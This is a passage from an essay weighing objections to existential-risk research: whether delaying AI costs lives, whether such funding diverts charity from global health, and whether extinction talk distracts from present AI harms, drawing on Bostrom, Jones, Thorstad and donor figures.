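These small numbers favour delay only if people use the time well enough to reduce the risk. Suppose a year of safety work removes 1% of the risk. For someone who puts the risk of extinction at 10%, that is a reduction of 0.1 percentage points, nearly three times what the 5% case requires. For someone who puts it at 1%, the reduction is only 0.01 points, and the delay would lead to more deaths than it prevents. So two people can agree on every value judgement in the calculation and still disagree about the delay, because one thinks AI is ten times as dangerous as the other does.

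Most people who die in a given year are old. If an averted death adds ten years of life and extinction takes forty years from each person, the break-even figure in the 5% case drops to about 0.009 points. A delay also loses fewer lives if clinical trials, rather than a shortage of ideas, hold up new treatments, and fewer still if it covers only the most capable systems while researchers keep the AI tools they already use. But rules that slow down medical software without restricting dangerous systems lose the three million lives without reducing the risk of extinction.

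### Astronomical Waste

Counting future people makes the estimated loss from delay much larger. *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) begins with a strong case for speed. Stars burn whether or not anyone uses their energy. A civilisation that settled the local supercluster, a group of galaxies with about 10^13 stars, could support ten billion people around an average star. Every second of delay therefore loses the potential for more than 10^13 human lives, and far more if minds can run on computers. A utilitarian who wants as many worthwhile lives as possible seems to have an overwhelming reason to hurry.

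He then used the same reasoning to argue for putting safety ahead of speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, while any delay that people can realistically cause lasts for years or decades. If civilisation could go on for a billion years, raising the probability that it gets started by one percentage point is worth 1% of that time, or ten million years. A total utilitarian, who wants the greatest sum of well-being, should accept a delay of that length in exchange. A one-year delay is therefore worthwhile if it cuts existential risk by more than a ten-millionth of a percentage point. On this view, the objection fails unless the delay adds almost no safety or makes the world more dangerous.

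Most people who complain about delay are thinking of patients alive today, though, and Bostrom answered them separately. On a person-affecting view, extinction would take perhaps forty years of life, on average, from each living person. He thought this put extinction in the same range as poverty, hunger and disease, so reducing existential risk would be a very important concern but would not dominate the others.

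He added, however, that some people alive now might live long enough to benefit from future technology, perhaps because researchers learn to stop ageing. He thought it overconfident to put the chance below 1%. If the benefit is huge, even a small chance of it matters a great deal, and people can only get it if the technology arrives before they die. Someone with a person-affecting view therefore has to weigh the risk of dying of old age against the risk of dying in a catastrophe. This restores much of the force of the objection to delay, in a paper that existential-risk researchers usually cite for the opposite conclusion.

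### How long to wait for superintelligence

Bostrom (2026) discusses this second case at length in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He rejects the comparison of developing superintelligence to Russian roulette and prefers to compare it to a dangerous heart operation, which may kill the patient, who will also die without it. The patient's illness corresponds to the deaths already occurring, about 170,000 every day.

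His simplest calculation gives people alive today an average of 40 more years without superintelligence. With it, he supposes that medicine could hold everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which works out at about 1,400 years. If launching the machine kills everyone with probability p, it raises life expectancy as long as

(1 − p) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any p below 97%. The startling figure comes almost entirely from the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would be 33%. Nobody knows whether AI can stop ageing, so the 97% is a consequence of a hope about medicine as much as a finding about risk.

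The choice is rarely between now and never, so he also asked how long to wait if safety work lowers the risk over time. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives these delays for some of the cases:

| Yearly reduction in the remaining risk | Starting risk 5% | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None | None |
| 10% | None | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |

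In this model, waiting is worthwhile as long as each year's gain in safety outweighs the deaths caused by a year's delay. If the risk falls by 10% each year, waiting stops being worthwhile once the risk reaches about 19%, which takes eight months from a starting risk of 20%. When safety work achieves little, waiting is pointless, so the first row shows no delay even at a risk of 50%.

The model probably exaggerates the harm of short delays. To get a life expectancy of 40 years, Bostrom assumes that 2.5% of people die each year. His own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to only about 0.76% of the population a year, because most people alive today are young and will die decades from now. With the lower rate, the same formula makes it best to launch when the risk falls to about 6% instead of 19%, and the wait from a starting risk of 20% grows from eight months to about eleven years. Eleven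 years is somewhat too long, since death rates among people alive today will rise as they age, but the correction still matters when deciding whether a pause of a few years is reasonable.

Bostrom tested other assumptions. If people value each year 3% less than the year before, waiting becomes more attractive. His formula then puts the highest acceptable risk for an immediate launch at about 44% when the only alternative is never to launch. If life after superintelligence would also be much better, waiting becomes less attractive again. Giving priority to the worst off also favours an earlier launch, because old, ill or poor people have more to gain from speed than young and comfortable people.

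He expects safety work to go fastest just after a system is ready, when researchers can study it directly. His slogan is "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should move quickly towards the capability and then pause for months or a few years before using it fully. He also warns that a pause could backfire by coming too early and discrediting later ones, driving the work into military programmes, or requiring a control apparatus that ends in tyranny. He thinks the least troublesome pause is one where the leading developer uses up its lead, because it ends when a rival catches up, and that a worldwide ban of the kind MIRI wants is the most likely to become permanent.

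Critics can use this analysis, but Bostrom says that it supports no particular policy on its own. It leaves out future generations, whose interests decided the matter for a total utilitarian in his 2003 argument. In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström nevertheless reads the paper as a case for accelerating AI, a position he finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances. He is 58 and doubts that he will reach 65 if the AI race continues.

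His reaction points to the deaths and the lack of consent that averages conceal. With a starting risk of 5% and safety improving by 10% a year, the best option in the model is to launch at once, which means 410 million expected deaths. Unlike a heart patient who agrees to an operation, the eight billion people facing this risk have not consented to it, and many of them would rather live their remaining forty years than gamble them on a chance of living a thousand.

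### Growth against the risk of extinction

The economist Charles Jones asks a similar question about wealth in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), which supposes that AI raises economic growth to 10% a year but carries a yearly risk of killing everyone. Americans' choices about risk suggest that they value a year of life at about $250,000, or six times the $40,000 that an average person consumes in a year. If the risk is 1%, a year of using AI gains people 10% of their consumption against an expected loss equal to 1% × 6 = 6%, so using it is worthwhile. If the risk is 2%, the expected loss is 12% and they should switch the AI off immediately. Jones calls the two risk figures "completely made up" and uses them to show that a small difference in risk can reverse the decision.

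As people grow richer, they value their lives more and extra consumption less, so even at 1% they should eventually stop running the AI. The right time to stop depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Economists often assume that each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being. If so, people should run the AI for 40 years, becoming 55 times richer and accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction. If well-being instead has a ceiling, as many economists think more realistic, they should stop within four and a half years, having accepted a risk of at most 4%.

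He also calculated the largest one-time risk worth taking for different benefits. In the table, the first column of figures is close to the assumption about doublings. The other two assume an upper limit on well-being, which people approach faster in the last column.

| What AI delivers | Almost no ceiling | Ceiling | Ceiling, approached faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% growth | 35% | 4.9% | 1.9% |
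| Unlimited consumption at once | 93% | 7.1% | 2.6% |
| 10% growth and half the death rate | 57% | 29% | 26.5% |

If there is a ceiling on how much people can benefit from wealth, even unlimited wealth justifies taking little risk, but longer life justifies taking a great deal. The strongest objection to delay is therefore that it holds back medicine that could extend lives. Appeals to abundance, which fill much of Andreessen's manifesto, are much weaker.

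Jones found that caring more about the future can raise the acceptable risk above 90% if AI halves the death rate. This seems to contradict *Astronomical Waste* because Jones and Bostrom made different assumptions. In Jones's model people either use AI or do without it forever, so future generations also lose its benefits, whereas Bostrom assumed in 2003 that a delay only postpones them. To use Jones's figure against a short pause, a critic would have to show that the pause would become permanent. Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, added safety work during a pause and growth from sources other than AI, and both weaken the case for accepting high risks. Houlden's original table of pauses contained a coding error, and in the corrected version some pause is worthwhile in cases where the original showed none.

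Society can also reduce the risk by spending money instead of delaying AI. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, starts from the $10 million value that official cost-benefit analysis assigns to a typical American life. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's income. In most of the cases he examined, spending at least 1% of national income a year on the problem pays for itself, even without counting future generations. Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism’s Limited Role*, argue that standard cost-benefit analysis already justifies much more government spending on preventing catastrophes. If these arguments are right, someone who cares only about people alive today can oppose a pause and still want far more of the research that ITIF and Pinker deplore.

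### Speeding up protection instead

Differential technological development is the idea of speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones, instead of slowing all technology. Bostrom proposed it in 2002, arguing, for example, that defences against tiny self-copying machines should exist before many states can build such machines as weapons. In biology, this would mean speeding up work on vaccines and pathogen detectors and holding back only a few experiments that make viruses more dangerous.

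The idea is a direct reply to the charge of delay. Its supporters mostly build things, many of which save lives whether or not a catastrophe ever threatens. Even within AI, rules can treat a drug-discovery program differently from an agent that can break into other people's computers. If Andreessen's critics want faster medicine and slower agents, slowing the agents would cause deaths only if those agents would have found cures.

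In AI, though, protective and dangerous work are hard to separate. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, several of whom worked on safety, published a way to train a system on people's judgements of its behaviour. They wanted machines to learn goals that nobody can write down. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) describes how OpenAI used the method on a language model. People preferred the answers of a model trained this way with 1.3 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, to those of a model with 175 billion that had not been trained this way. The method then helped to make ChatGPT a product that millions of people wanted, and the race between companies sped up. Because the work made systems both better behaved and more useful, a company that sells them has a strong reason to fund this kind of research first.

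Some safety work produces much less that developers can sell. Tests for dangerous abilities, methods for detecting deception and secure storage for a model's parameters all cost money and may delay a release. A funder who wants protections to catch up with the dangers would do better to start with this work, since companies have less reason to pay for it. MIRI responded more drastically by keeping its results secret, which also prevented others from using them.

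Techniques that only improve safety can still increase risk. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, points out that selfish actors should accept larger gambles than are good for humanity, so spreading safety techniques may not always reduce existential risk. Suppose a company's owners will launch a system once the chance of catastrophe falls below 20%. At 30%, they wait. If a new technique cuts the chance to 15%, they launch, and everyone else faces a 15% risk that they would otherwise have avoided for a while. The technique makes people safer only if the owners' tolerance for risk also falls or someone else can block the launch.

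## The objection that money is taken from present-day suffering

A donor who pays for research on human extinction could have bought mosquito nets instead. Some critics conclude that this research leads to deaths even if it slows no technology, because it uses charitable money that would have relieved suffering now. Their objection makes three claims, each of which needs its own evidence. The first is about what donors would otherwise have done, the second is about how much good a pound does in each use, and the third is that people alive now have a stronger right to help than people who may never exist.

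### Where the money goes

Two American organisations handle most of the money that effective altruists direct. GiveWell looks for programmes, mainly in health, that save or improve the most lives per dollar, and raises money for them. Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, mainly gives away the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It funds work on several causes, including health, farm animals and catastrophic risks.

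Moore (2026), in *Updates on the effective giving ecosystem 2026*, estimates that the movement's organisations moved about $2 billion in 2025, up from about $1.2 billion in 2024. The table applies his percentages for each cause to his totals. He calculated the percentages from a spreadsheet that is not public and calls them a rough look.

| 2025 | All causes | Catastrophic risks | Global health |
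|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $1 billion | $500 million | $350 million |
| GiveWell, without Coefficient's money | $490 million | None | $490 million |
| All others | $490 million | $100 million | $200 million |
| Total | $2 billion | $600 million | $1 billion |

A large share of the funding for work on catastrophic risks goes to AI. Coefficient Giving's grants for technical AI safety research rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025, according to Alexander Berger's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* shows that the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main donor is CSER co-founder Jaan Tallinn, gave about $30 million, 86% of it to AI. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) estimates that Longview Philanthropy directed over $60 million, but Moore puts the figure at about $30 million. Manifund, which publishes the bulletin, describes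 many of the bulletin's numbers as best guesses. AI safety probably received around $200 million from these three funders, not counting Coefficient's grants for AI policy.

These sums are small compared with other giving. The Gates Foundation alone gave $4.5 billion in 2025, according to Devex's *Money Matters* (2026). No complete count of worldwide philanthropy exists, but Berger gave a sense of the American total in an interview with Smith (2026), *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*. He said $40 billion a year would be less than a tenth of American philanthropy, which puts the total above $400 billion. Wealthy governments gave a little over $200 billion in official aid in 2024, according to the OECD. The $600 million for catastrophic risks is about 0.1% of American philanthropy and official aid combined. If governments cut their aid by 1%, poor countries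 would lose about $2 billion, more than three times the amount spent on catastrophic risks.

Critics can fairly reply that the comparison should be with the movement's own money, about 30% of which goes to catastrophic risks. GiveWell's donors set out to help people as cheaply as possible, so moving a dollar out of malaria prevention probably does more harm than moving one out of an average charity.

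### What donors would have done instead

The first claim is most plausible for Coefficient Giving, because its staff choose between the causes. They try to spend so that one more dollar would do about as much good in any area, and Berger admits that they still face "some zero-sum budget decisions". Its grants for technical AI safety grew by $111 million in 2025. That increase could have saved about 22,000 people at $5,000 a life, which is close to the cost of saving a life through GiveWell's programmes.

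The claim that money is diverted from relieving present-day suffering is much weaker for donors who gave because they feared a catastrophe. There is no sign that Tallinn would have donated to buy mosquito nets if he had never worried about AI.

The objection hardly fits CSER. Part of the centre's money is academic. Bodies such as the Leverhulme Trust, which paid for CSER's sister centre, fund research, so other scholars would probably have received that money if CSER had never existed. Some of its philanthropic income might have gone to the poor. If the centre costs $3 million a year and a third of that would otherwise have reached GiveWell, the loss would be 200 lives a year. The cost and the share are both guesses. A loss of that size would be small compared with the effects of large donors' decisions, but it would still need a justification.

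Global health funding from outside Coefficient Giving has grown alongside funding for existential risk, when it should have fallen or at least stalled if risk were draining money from health. By Moore's estimates, this health funding roughly doubled between 2024 and 2025, from about $325 million to $690 million, while catastrophic risks rose from about 20% of the movement's money to 30%, or from roughly $240 million to $600 million. GiveWell raised $616 million in its 2025 financial year, 49% more than the year before, and only $100 million of it came from Coefficient, according to GiveWell's *Metrics Report 2025* (2026).

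The record for earlier years is less clear. Jacco (2025) at first reported in *Historical EA funding data 2025 update* that global health funding was being squeezed to pay for AI and other long-term priorities, then withdrew some of the conclusions after readers supplied missing data. One reader calculated from the original figures that funding fell for both health (by 9%) and long-term risks (by 13%) between 2022 and 2024, which should not have happened if the two causes had simply been dividing a fixed total.

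The largest recent change favoured the poor. On 8 December 2025, Coefficient Giving's board set aside $175 million for GiveWell's recommendations in 2026 (GiveWell, 2025), and seven months later Coefficient raised the sum to $1 billion. *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell's Recommendations to $1 Billion* (Coefficient Giving, 2026) says the main reason is that Coefficient expects much more money in future, from Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation and from other donors. Another reason to spend sooner is that AI may make the world so much richer that poor people will need less charity later. In this case, beliefs about transformative AI increased spending on present suffering. However, Coefficient describes the increase as a one-off and warns that the expected money depends on volatile assets and may never arrive.

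The same decision drew the opposite complaint. In *Eric Dalva's Quick takes*, Dalva called the extra money for GiveWell a bad decision, assuming it would leave less for other causes, but softened this criticism after hearing that it might not.

These figures can't show what health programmes would have received if nobody had worried about extinction. A proper test would need complete records of the same donors' giving over many years, and a comparison with similar donors who never took up existential risk. It would also need an event that changed donors' interest in AI without changing their wealth. The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 might have been one, but the crypto exchange FTX, one of the movement's biggest funders, went bankrupt in the same month, and nobody can separate the two effects. A fundraiser could get a better answer by telling a random selection of new donors about existential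 risk, telling the rest only about global health, and recording what both groups give over the next five years.

Until someone runs such a trial, the fairest reading is that Coefficient Giving does divert some of its budget from relieving present-day suffering, though nobody knows how much, and that this has not stopped health spending from growing.

### What a billion dollars would have to achieve

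Even if every dollar came out of global health, the second claim could still be wrong, because research on catastrophes might do more good than the health programmes. GiveWell's estimates provide a benchmark for that research, and are based on grants made in 2022–2024 to the four programmes in its *Our Top Charities* (2025).

At a round figure of $5,000 per life, $1 billion saves

1,000,000,000 ÷ 5,000 = 200,000 lives.

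If only the 8.2 billion people now alive count, the same billion spent on preventing extinction does as much good when it cuts the risk by

200,000 ÷ 8.2 billion ≈ 0.000024,

or 0.0024 percentage points. The table repeats the calculation for each programme.

| Programme | Cost per life saved | Lives saved by $1 billion | Fall in extinction risk needed to match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vitamin A supplements | $3,500 | 286,000 | 0.0035 points |
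| Preventive malaria medicine | $4,000 | 250,000 | 0.0030 points |
| Cash incentives for vaccination | $4,500 | 222,000 | 0.0027 points |
| Mosquito nets | $5,500 | 182,000 | 0.0022 points |

GiveWell's results for 2025 fit this range. It directed $427 million that year and expects the grants to save about 86,000 lives, or one for every $5,000, although some of the grants had other aims, such as reducing anaemia.

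Counting years of life instead of lives raises the 0.0024 points to about 0.0037, because these programmes mostly save young children, who may have sixty years ahead of them, while extinction would take about forty years from the average person. But an extra billion would do less good than the first, because the cheapest programmes already have money. In 2026 GiveWell lowered its minimum standard from eight times its benchmark to six (*Scaling Our Impact, with Support from a $1 Billion Commitment*, 2026), so the weakest programme it funds may now cost a third more for the same good. At $6,700 a life, the original 0.0024 points would fall to 0.0018. Research on catastrophes presumably has diminishing returns as well, but nobody has estimated them.

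Whether a billion dollars could achieve this depends on how much risk there is to remove. Shulman and Thornley start from Toby Ord's estimates for the next hundred years, which are 10% for an AI catastrophe, 3% for an engineered pandemic and 5% for a full-scale nuclear war. If the three are independent, the chance of at least one is

1 − 0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95 ≈ 17%,

or about 1.85% per decade if the risk is constant. They count only events that kill at least five billion people. To save 200,000 lives in expectation, the billion must then lower the decade's risk by 0.004 points, about one part in 460. That does not sound absurd for a sum larger than everything the movement spent on catastrophic risks in 2025. But someone who thinks Ord's figures are a hundred times too high would need the same billion to remove more than a fifth of the risk, and could reasonably choose the mosquito nets.

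### Thorstad's case that the value is inflated

If Bostrom's 10^16 possible future lives are at stake, the billion only has to lower the risk of extinction by two billionths of a percentage point to do as much good as it would if spent on present-day suffering. David Thorstad, a philosopher then at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, thinks such figures rest on bad arithmetic. He accepts, for the sake of argument, that possible people count and that more happy lives are better, so longtermists can't dismiss him as merely having different values.

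Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, begins with the billion years over which Bostrom's future people would live. That is ten million centuries, and humanity has to survive every one of them. If the risk per century is r, the chance of surviving them all is

(1 − r)^10,000,000.

For this to reach even 10^-8, the tiny reduction in Bostrom's example, the risk per century, r, must be no more than about two in a million. Many longtermists put this century's risk at 15–20%, roughly a hundred thousand times higher. A reduction in risk that looks minute therefore requires an enormous improvement in safety, most of it in centuries that nobody alive can influence.

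The second mistake is to ignore other dangers. In 2017 Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who later ran Coefficient Giving's biosecurity grants, modelled a $250 billion programme that reduces the risk of biological extinction by 1%. They assumed that ten billion people would live on Earth for a million years if no biological catastrophe killed them, and estimated that the programme would cost between 13 cents and $1,600 per year of life saved. But people who escape a pandemic can still die in a nuclear war. Thorstad added the other risks to the model and assumed that the programme would lower biological risk only in the present century. The table gives some of the results.

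| Biological extinction risk per century | Cost per life-year if total risk is 20% per century | Cost per life-year if total risk is 1% per century |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | $250 | Impossible |
| 0.5% | $1,000 | $50 |
| 0.014% | $35,000 | $1,800 |
| 0.008% | $60,000 | $3,000 |

The top right entry is impossible because biological risk alone would exceed the total risk. Thorstad estimates that the best global health programmes cost about $100 per life-year. Biosecurity is more cost-effective in only one row, where total risk is low and biological risk makes up half of it. His comparison also leaves out any long-term benefits of saving people now, and including them would favour global health further. Both his version and the original assume that $250 billion buys a 1% reduction, but no evidence supports that figure over one ten times higher or lower.

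The third mistake is to assume that the world's population will stay high. Standard demographic models give a significant chance that it will fall well below the one billion that Bostrom conservatively assumed.

### Why high risk makes prevention less valuable

Thorstad's other objection is harder to accept at first sight. People usually think that the more danger humanity is in, the more valuable it is to reduce the danger. *High risk, low reward* uses a simple model, which Ord devised, to show why that can be wrong. Suppose every century of human life has the same value v and carries the same risk r of extinction. The expected value of the future is then

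v × (1 − r) ÷ r,

which is only four centuries' worth at a risk of 20%, and nearly a thousand at 0.1%. Getting through the present century secures that future and the century itself, together worth v ÷ r. An action that cuts this century's risk by a fraction f lowers it by f × r, so its value is

f × r × (v ÷ r) = f × v.

The level of risk cancels out of the calculation, so halving a 20% risk is worth the same as halving a 2% risk. Removing all of this century's risk is worth one more century of human life. If risk stays high, whoever survives this century will probably die in a later catastrophe before long.

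One more century of human life is still a great deal. The next table applies the model to the billion dollars, assuming ten billion people who each live for a century.

| Who counts, and how long humanity lasts | Lives at stake | Fall in extinction risk needed to match 200,000 lives |
|---|---|---|
| Only people alive now | 8.2 × 10^9 | 0.0024 points |
| Future people too, with risk staying at 20% per century | 5 × 10^10 | 0.0004 points |
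| Future people too, with risk staying at 1% per century | 10^12 | 0.00002 points |
| Bostrom's billion years | 10^16 | 0.000000002 points |

If the risk stays at 20%, counting future people makes prevention only about six times as valuable as counting the living alone. A donor who holds that view has to compare projects carefully, because including future people no longer guarantees that prevention is the better choice.

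Assuming that later centuries are more valuable than this one strengthens the case for reducing risk less than one might expect. If value grows in proportion to time, so that the tenth century from now is worth ten times the present one, cutting a 20% risk by a tenth in this century alone is still worth only half as much as the present century. If value doesn't grow, cutting the risk by a tenth in every future century is worth five-ninths as much as the present century.

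The best reply is that risk is high now but will soon fall to a very low level, which philosophers call the time of perils hypothesis. Take 20% this century and one in ten thousand in every later one. Surviving this century then secures about 10,000 centuries, and cutting its risk by a tenth is worth

0.02 × 10,000 = 200 centuries.

If the dangerous period lasts ten centuries, the figure drops to about 27. The astronomical case for existential-risk research therefore depends on how soon and how completely the danger ends. Supporters expect people to learn to manage their new technologies. Thorstad considers the hypothesis poorly supported, and that seems right for now, since inventors keep producing new dangers and nobody can observe the risk in the year 3000. But it might be true, and even a modest chance that it is raises the expected value of prevention considerably.

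### The effect nobody can measure

All these calculations require an estimate of how much a given grant lowers the risk. Health researchers can test their interventions. In a large randomised trial, for example, giving children the antibiotic azithromycin cut child mortality by about 14%, and Coefficient Giving now pays for infants in Burkina Faso to receive it. Nobody can run such a trial on human extinction, because it has never happened and no one would survive to record it.

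Coefficient's summary of its own achievements reflects this. Berger reports that its health work has saved over 100,000 lives, and that its early AI safety grants helped to start a research field and paid for training programmes. The organisers of MATS, one of these programmes, say that over 80% of its former participants now work full-time on AI safety and security. More trained researchers may well make AI safer, but their number does not show by how much.

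Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, received a $36 million grant from Coefficient in November 2025. According to Smith, it was also one of the two main outside groups that OpenAI brought in to analyse the break-in at Hugging Face. If saving a life costs $5,000, $36 million would save 7,200 people. To match that, counting only people alive today, the grant would have to lower the risk of extinction by slightly less than one in a million. Redwood's work was clearly useful, but whether it lowered the risk by one in a million, one in a thousand or not at all is a matter of opinion, and experts' estimates of the total risk differ by far more than one in a million. A grant could even increase the risk if it helps developers build dangerous systems sooner.

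Asteroid detection is the main exception. Astronomers can count the large asteroids, calculate their orbits and see how much of the danger remains. But asteroid impacts are among the smaller existential risks, so the best evidence is for work that can reduce the total risk relatively little.

Nobody has measured the effect, so the second claim is neither proven nor disproven. The effect may still be real, and a donor who refused to pay for anything unmeasurable would never have funded the first climate scientists. GiveWell's programmes have much better evidence, but existential-risk research could be more valuable, and which is the better use of money depends on guesses about probability that no data constrain. CSER is somewhat easier to defend than the large donors because it costs so little. With the guessed budget of $3 million, it would have to save the equivalent of 600 lives a year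 to match GiveWell's programmes, and a single good recommendation on laboratory safety might do that without preventing extinction.

### Strong longtermism and the claims of people alive now

In *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021), the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill defend strong longtermism, the view that in the most important decisions people face today, the best options are those that do most for the far future. They also argue that when the stakes are high enough, people ought to choose such an option if it requires little personal sacrifice and violates no serious moral constraint.

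In *Bednets versus Rocket Ships*, Hupfer compares what $100 achieves when spent on different causes. Spending it on bednets saves 0.025 lives. On Greaves and MacAskill's figures, it adds around 300,000 future lives if spent on deflecting asteroids, 200 million if spent on preparing for pandemics and a trillion if spent on preventing an AI takeover. For early asteroid detection, Thorstad quotes a far lower estimate from the same two philosophers of about 700 lives for $100, or 14 cents a life. The two estimates probably assume futures of different sizes, and Thorstad's objections apply to both.

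The moral part of the case starts from the idea that it does not matter when a person lives. Hupfer recounts MacAskill's example of a hiker who drops a piece of glass on a path. Whoever steps on it suffers the same harm whether that happens tomorrow or in a hundred years. The example is convincing for people who will exist, and it supports storing nuclear waste safely. It is less convincing for extinction, which prevents people from existing. On a person-affecting view, people who never exist are not harmed.

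Hupfer's own objection is that if many donors follow the theory for a long time, money gradually moves away from the people in greatest need, most of them in poor countries. A single donor who prefers the far future hurts nobody very much, but she compares the cumulative effect to a law that steadily shifts resources from a minority to its neighbours without mentioning the minority. After a decade the minority is much worse off, and it seems fair to say that the law has seriously harmed it.

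Longtermists could answer that they accept limits on doing harm. Hupfer thinks this leaves them with a dilemma. If the limit is absolute, neglecting the poor year after year is wrong and strong longtermism fails. If high enough stakes can override the limit, trillions of possible lives will always override it. She concludes that longtermists must either accept the systematic neglect of present people or find a new principle, and she finds none that fits the rest of their theory.

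The dilemma works well against strong longtermism in its pure form. It is less clear that giving less than before counts as harming someone rather than failing to help, a distinction that matters a great deal to many of the people whom the theory offends. Large donors have also not behaved as Hupfer predicted so far. Coefficient Giving deliberately divides its money between different moral outlooks, a policy it calls worldview diversification, and its surge in funding for GiveWell is the opposite of the neglect she fears. The policy does support her in one respect, because it protects the poor by declining to follow strong longtermism fully.

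The philosopher Alice Crary rejects more of the reasoning. In *The toxic ideology of longtermism*, she argues that longtermism diverts attention from current misery and leaves harmful social and economic structures unexamined. She objects that longtermists treat climate change as less urgent if some people would survive it, although it is already killing and displacing many, especially racialised and Indigenous people. She also cites a young longtermist who once argued that saving lives in rich countries matters substantially more than saving lives in poor countries, because people in rich countries are more innovative and productive. Valuing present lives mainly for their effects on the distant future can lead to this conclusion, which comes close to denying that a poor person's death matters in itself.

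On Crary's argument, living people might have a stronger claim even if a calculation of total benefit favours future people. If rich countries helped to cause someone's poverty or exposure to floods, they owe that person something, and they can't meet that obligation by benefiting a stranger in a million years. This is a serious reason to reject strong longtermism, but it leaves open how much of a donor's money should go towards such obligations and what to do with the rest.

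It also doesn't support the usual form of the objection. Crary thinks effective altruists' work on poverty has the same fault, because they add up well-being from a detached point of view and neglect the injustice that keeps people poor. She prefers movements for social change to distributing mosquito nets. A critic who uses GiveWell's $5,000 figure to condemn existential-risk research cannot also rely on Crary, because she rejects that kind of calculation.

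Peter Singer, whose ethics inspired effective altruism, takes a middle position that Crary quotes and rejects. He thinks that helping people escape poverty and get an education is about as likely as anything else to improve the long-term future, and will have done good even if it does not. It would be an odd coincidence if the best way to help today's poor were also the best way to prevent an engineered pandemic, and Singer's argument gives little reason to expect this. His position is still attractive when nobody can measure the alternative.

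Much of the criticism in this debate applies only loosely to CSER. Crary might still find the centre's work on global justice too close to longtermism, but that work addresses the structures she says longtermists ignore.

### The case that leaves future people out

People alive now would also die in a catastrophe, so giving them priority does not rule out spending money to prevent one. Shulman and Thornley base their case for government action on this point. From their figure of 1.85% per decade, they calculate that an American alive today has about a 1% chance of being killed in a nuclear war, engineered pandemic or AI disaster in the next ten years, about ten times the chance of dying in a car accident. Governments already pay to make roads safer, and the same reasoning supports paying for better protective equipment, prototype vaccines and safer laboratories.

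Shulman and Thornley think longtermists should welcome this argument because the usual longtermist one "overshoots". If trillions of future lives count in full, a government should demand extreme sacrifices from its citizens for tiny reductions in risk. Voters would not accept this, so a democratic government can't base its policy on it. Voters would accept a policy that counts only living people, and Shulman and Thornley expect it to reduce existential risk by almost as much.

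The argument answers the third claim well. Its limit appears when the comparison is with malaria. Take Millett and Snyder-Beattie's $250 billion programme with their highest estimate of biological risk, 2% per century. Cutting that by 1% lowers the risk by 0.02 percentage points, which saves

0.0002 × 8.2 billion ≈ 1.6 million

of the people alive now, at about $150,000 each. That is a bargain at the official American value of $10 million a life. Even if the United States paid for everything and counted only its own 340 million people, each life would cost about $3.7 million. But $150,000 is thirty times what GiveWell's programmes need to save a life. The programme passes the government's test easily and fails the charity's by a wide margin.

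At the lower estimate of 0.014%, the measure costs over $20 million per life and fails both tests. Shulman and Thornley's own case also depends on Ord's probabilities. They point out that a measure is often worthwhile as long as the true risks exceed some low value. This makes their conclusion less uncertain than the estimates behind it, but it does not help justify measures as expensive as this one.

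The two tests differ because the money has different alternative uses. A government that spends less on preventing catastrophes will probably spend the difference on its own citizens, at a far higher cost per life than in a poor country. A donor to Coefficient Giving can send the money to Burkina Faso instead. Shulman and Thornley therefore show that governments should do more, which is largely what CSER advises them to do, but not that a philanthropist who cares only about living people should choose AI safety over vitamin A. To justify that choice, the philanthropist must believe that the particular grant lowers the risk unusually cheaply, as it might if a small research group persuades a government to spend its own money well.

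Shulman and Thornley's approach also provides little for projects that would mainly help later generations, such as refuges from which survivors could rebuild civilisation. They suggest that longtermists persuade the public to want such projects, and that governments then fund as much as people are willing to pay for.

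## The objection that talk of extinction distracts from harms AI does now

Some critics think that warnings about human extinction draw attention away from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions, exploited workers, surveillance and fraud. A newspaper has only one front page, and a parliamentary committee has time for only so many hearings. This complaint is separate from the one about diverted money, because a warning that costs almost nothing to publish can still crowd other subjects out of the news.

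### The claim and who makes it

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR). Days after the Future of Life Institute published a letter asking AI laboratories to pause, she and three co-authors of an earlier paper on the dangers of language models replied in a statement from DAIR (2023). They wrote, "It is dangerous to distract ourselves with a fantasized AI-enabled utopia or apocalypse". They complained that the letter's signatories had ignored the exploitation of workers, the taking of data without permission, the flood of synthetic media and the concentration of power. They wanted laws that make companies disclose their training data and answer for what their products produce.

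The best-known version of this objection is Nature's June 2023 editorial *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*. It argued that the image of an all-powerful machine spurs countries to compete for it, which attracts investment to technology firms and weakens the case for regulating them. It added that such talk lets a homogeneous group of executives and technologists dominate the debate and leaves out other communities.

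Nancy Jecker and four other ethicists think people lose interest in ordinary harms when they compare them with extinction. "Why worry about algorithmic bias when we face a robot apocalypse?" they ask in *Beyond the robot apocalypse*. AlgorithmWatch, a campaigning organisation, makes a milder objection in *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025). It takes long-term risks seriously but objects to the outsized attention that superintelligence gets when highly capable models already need governing.

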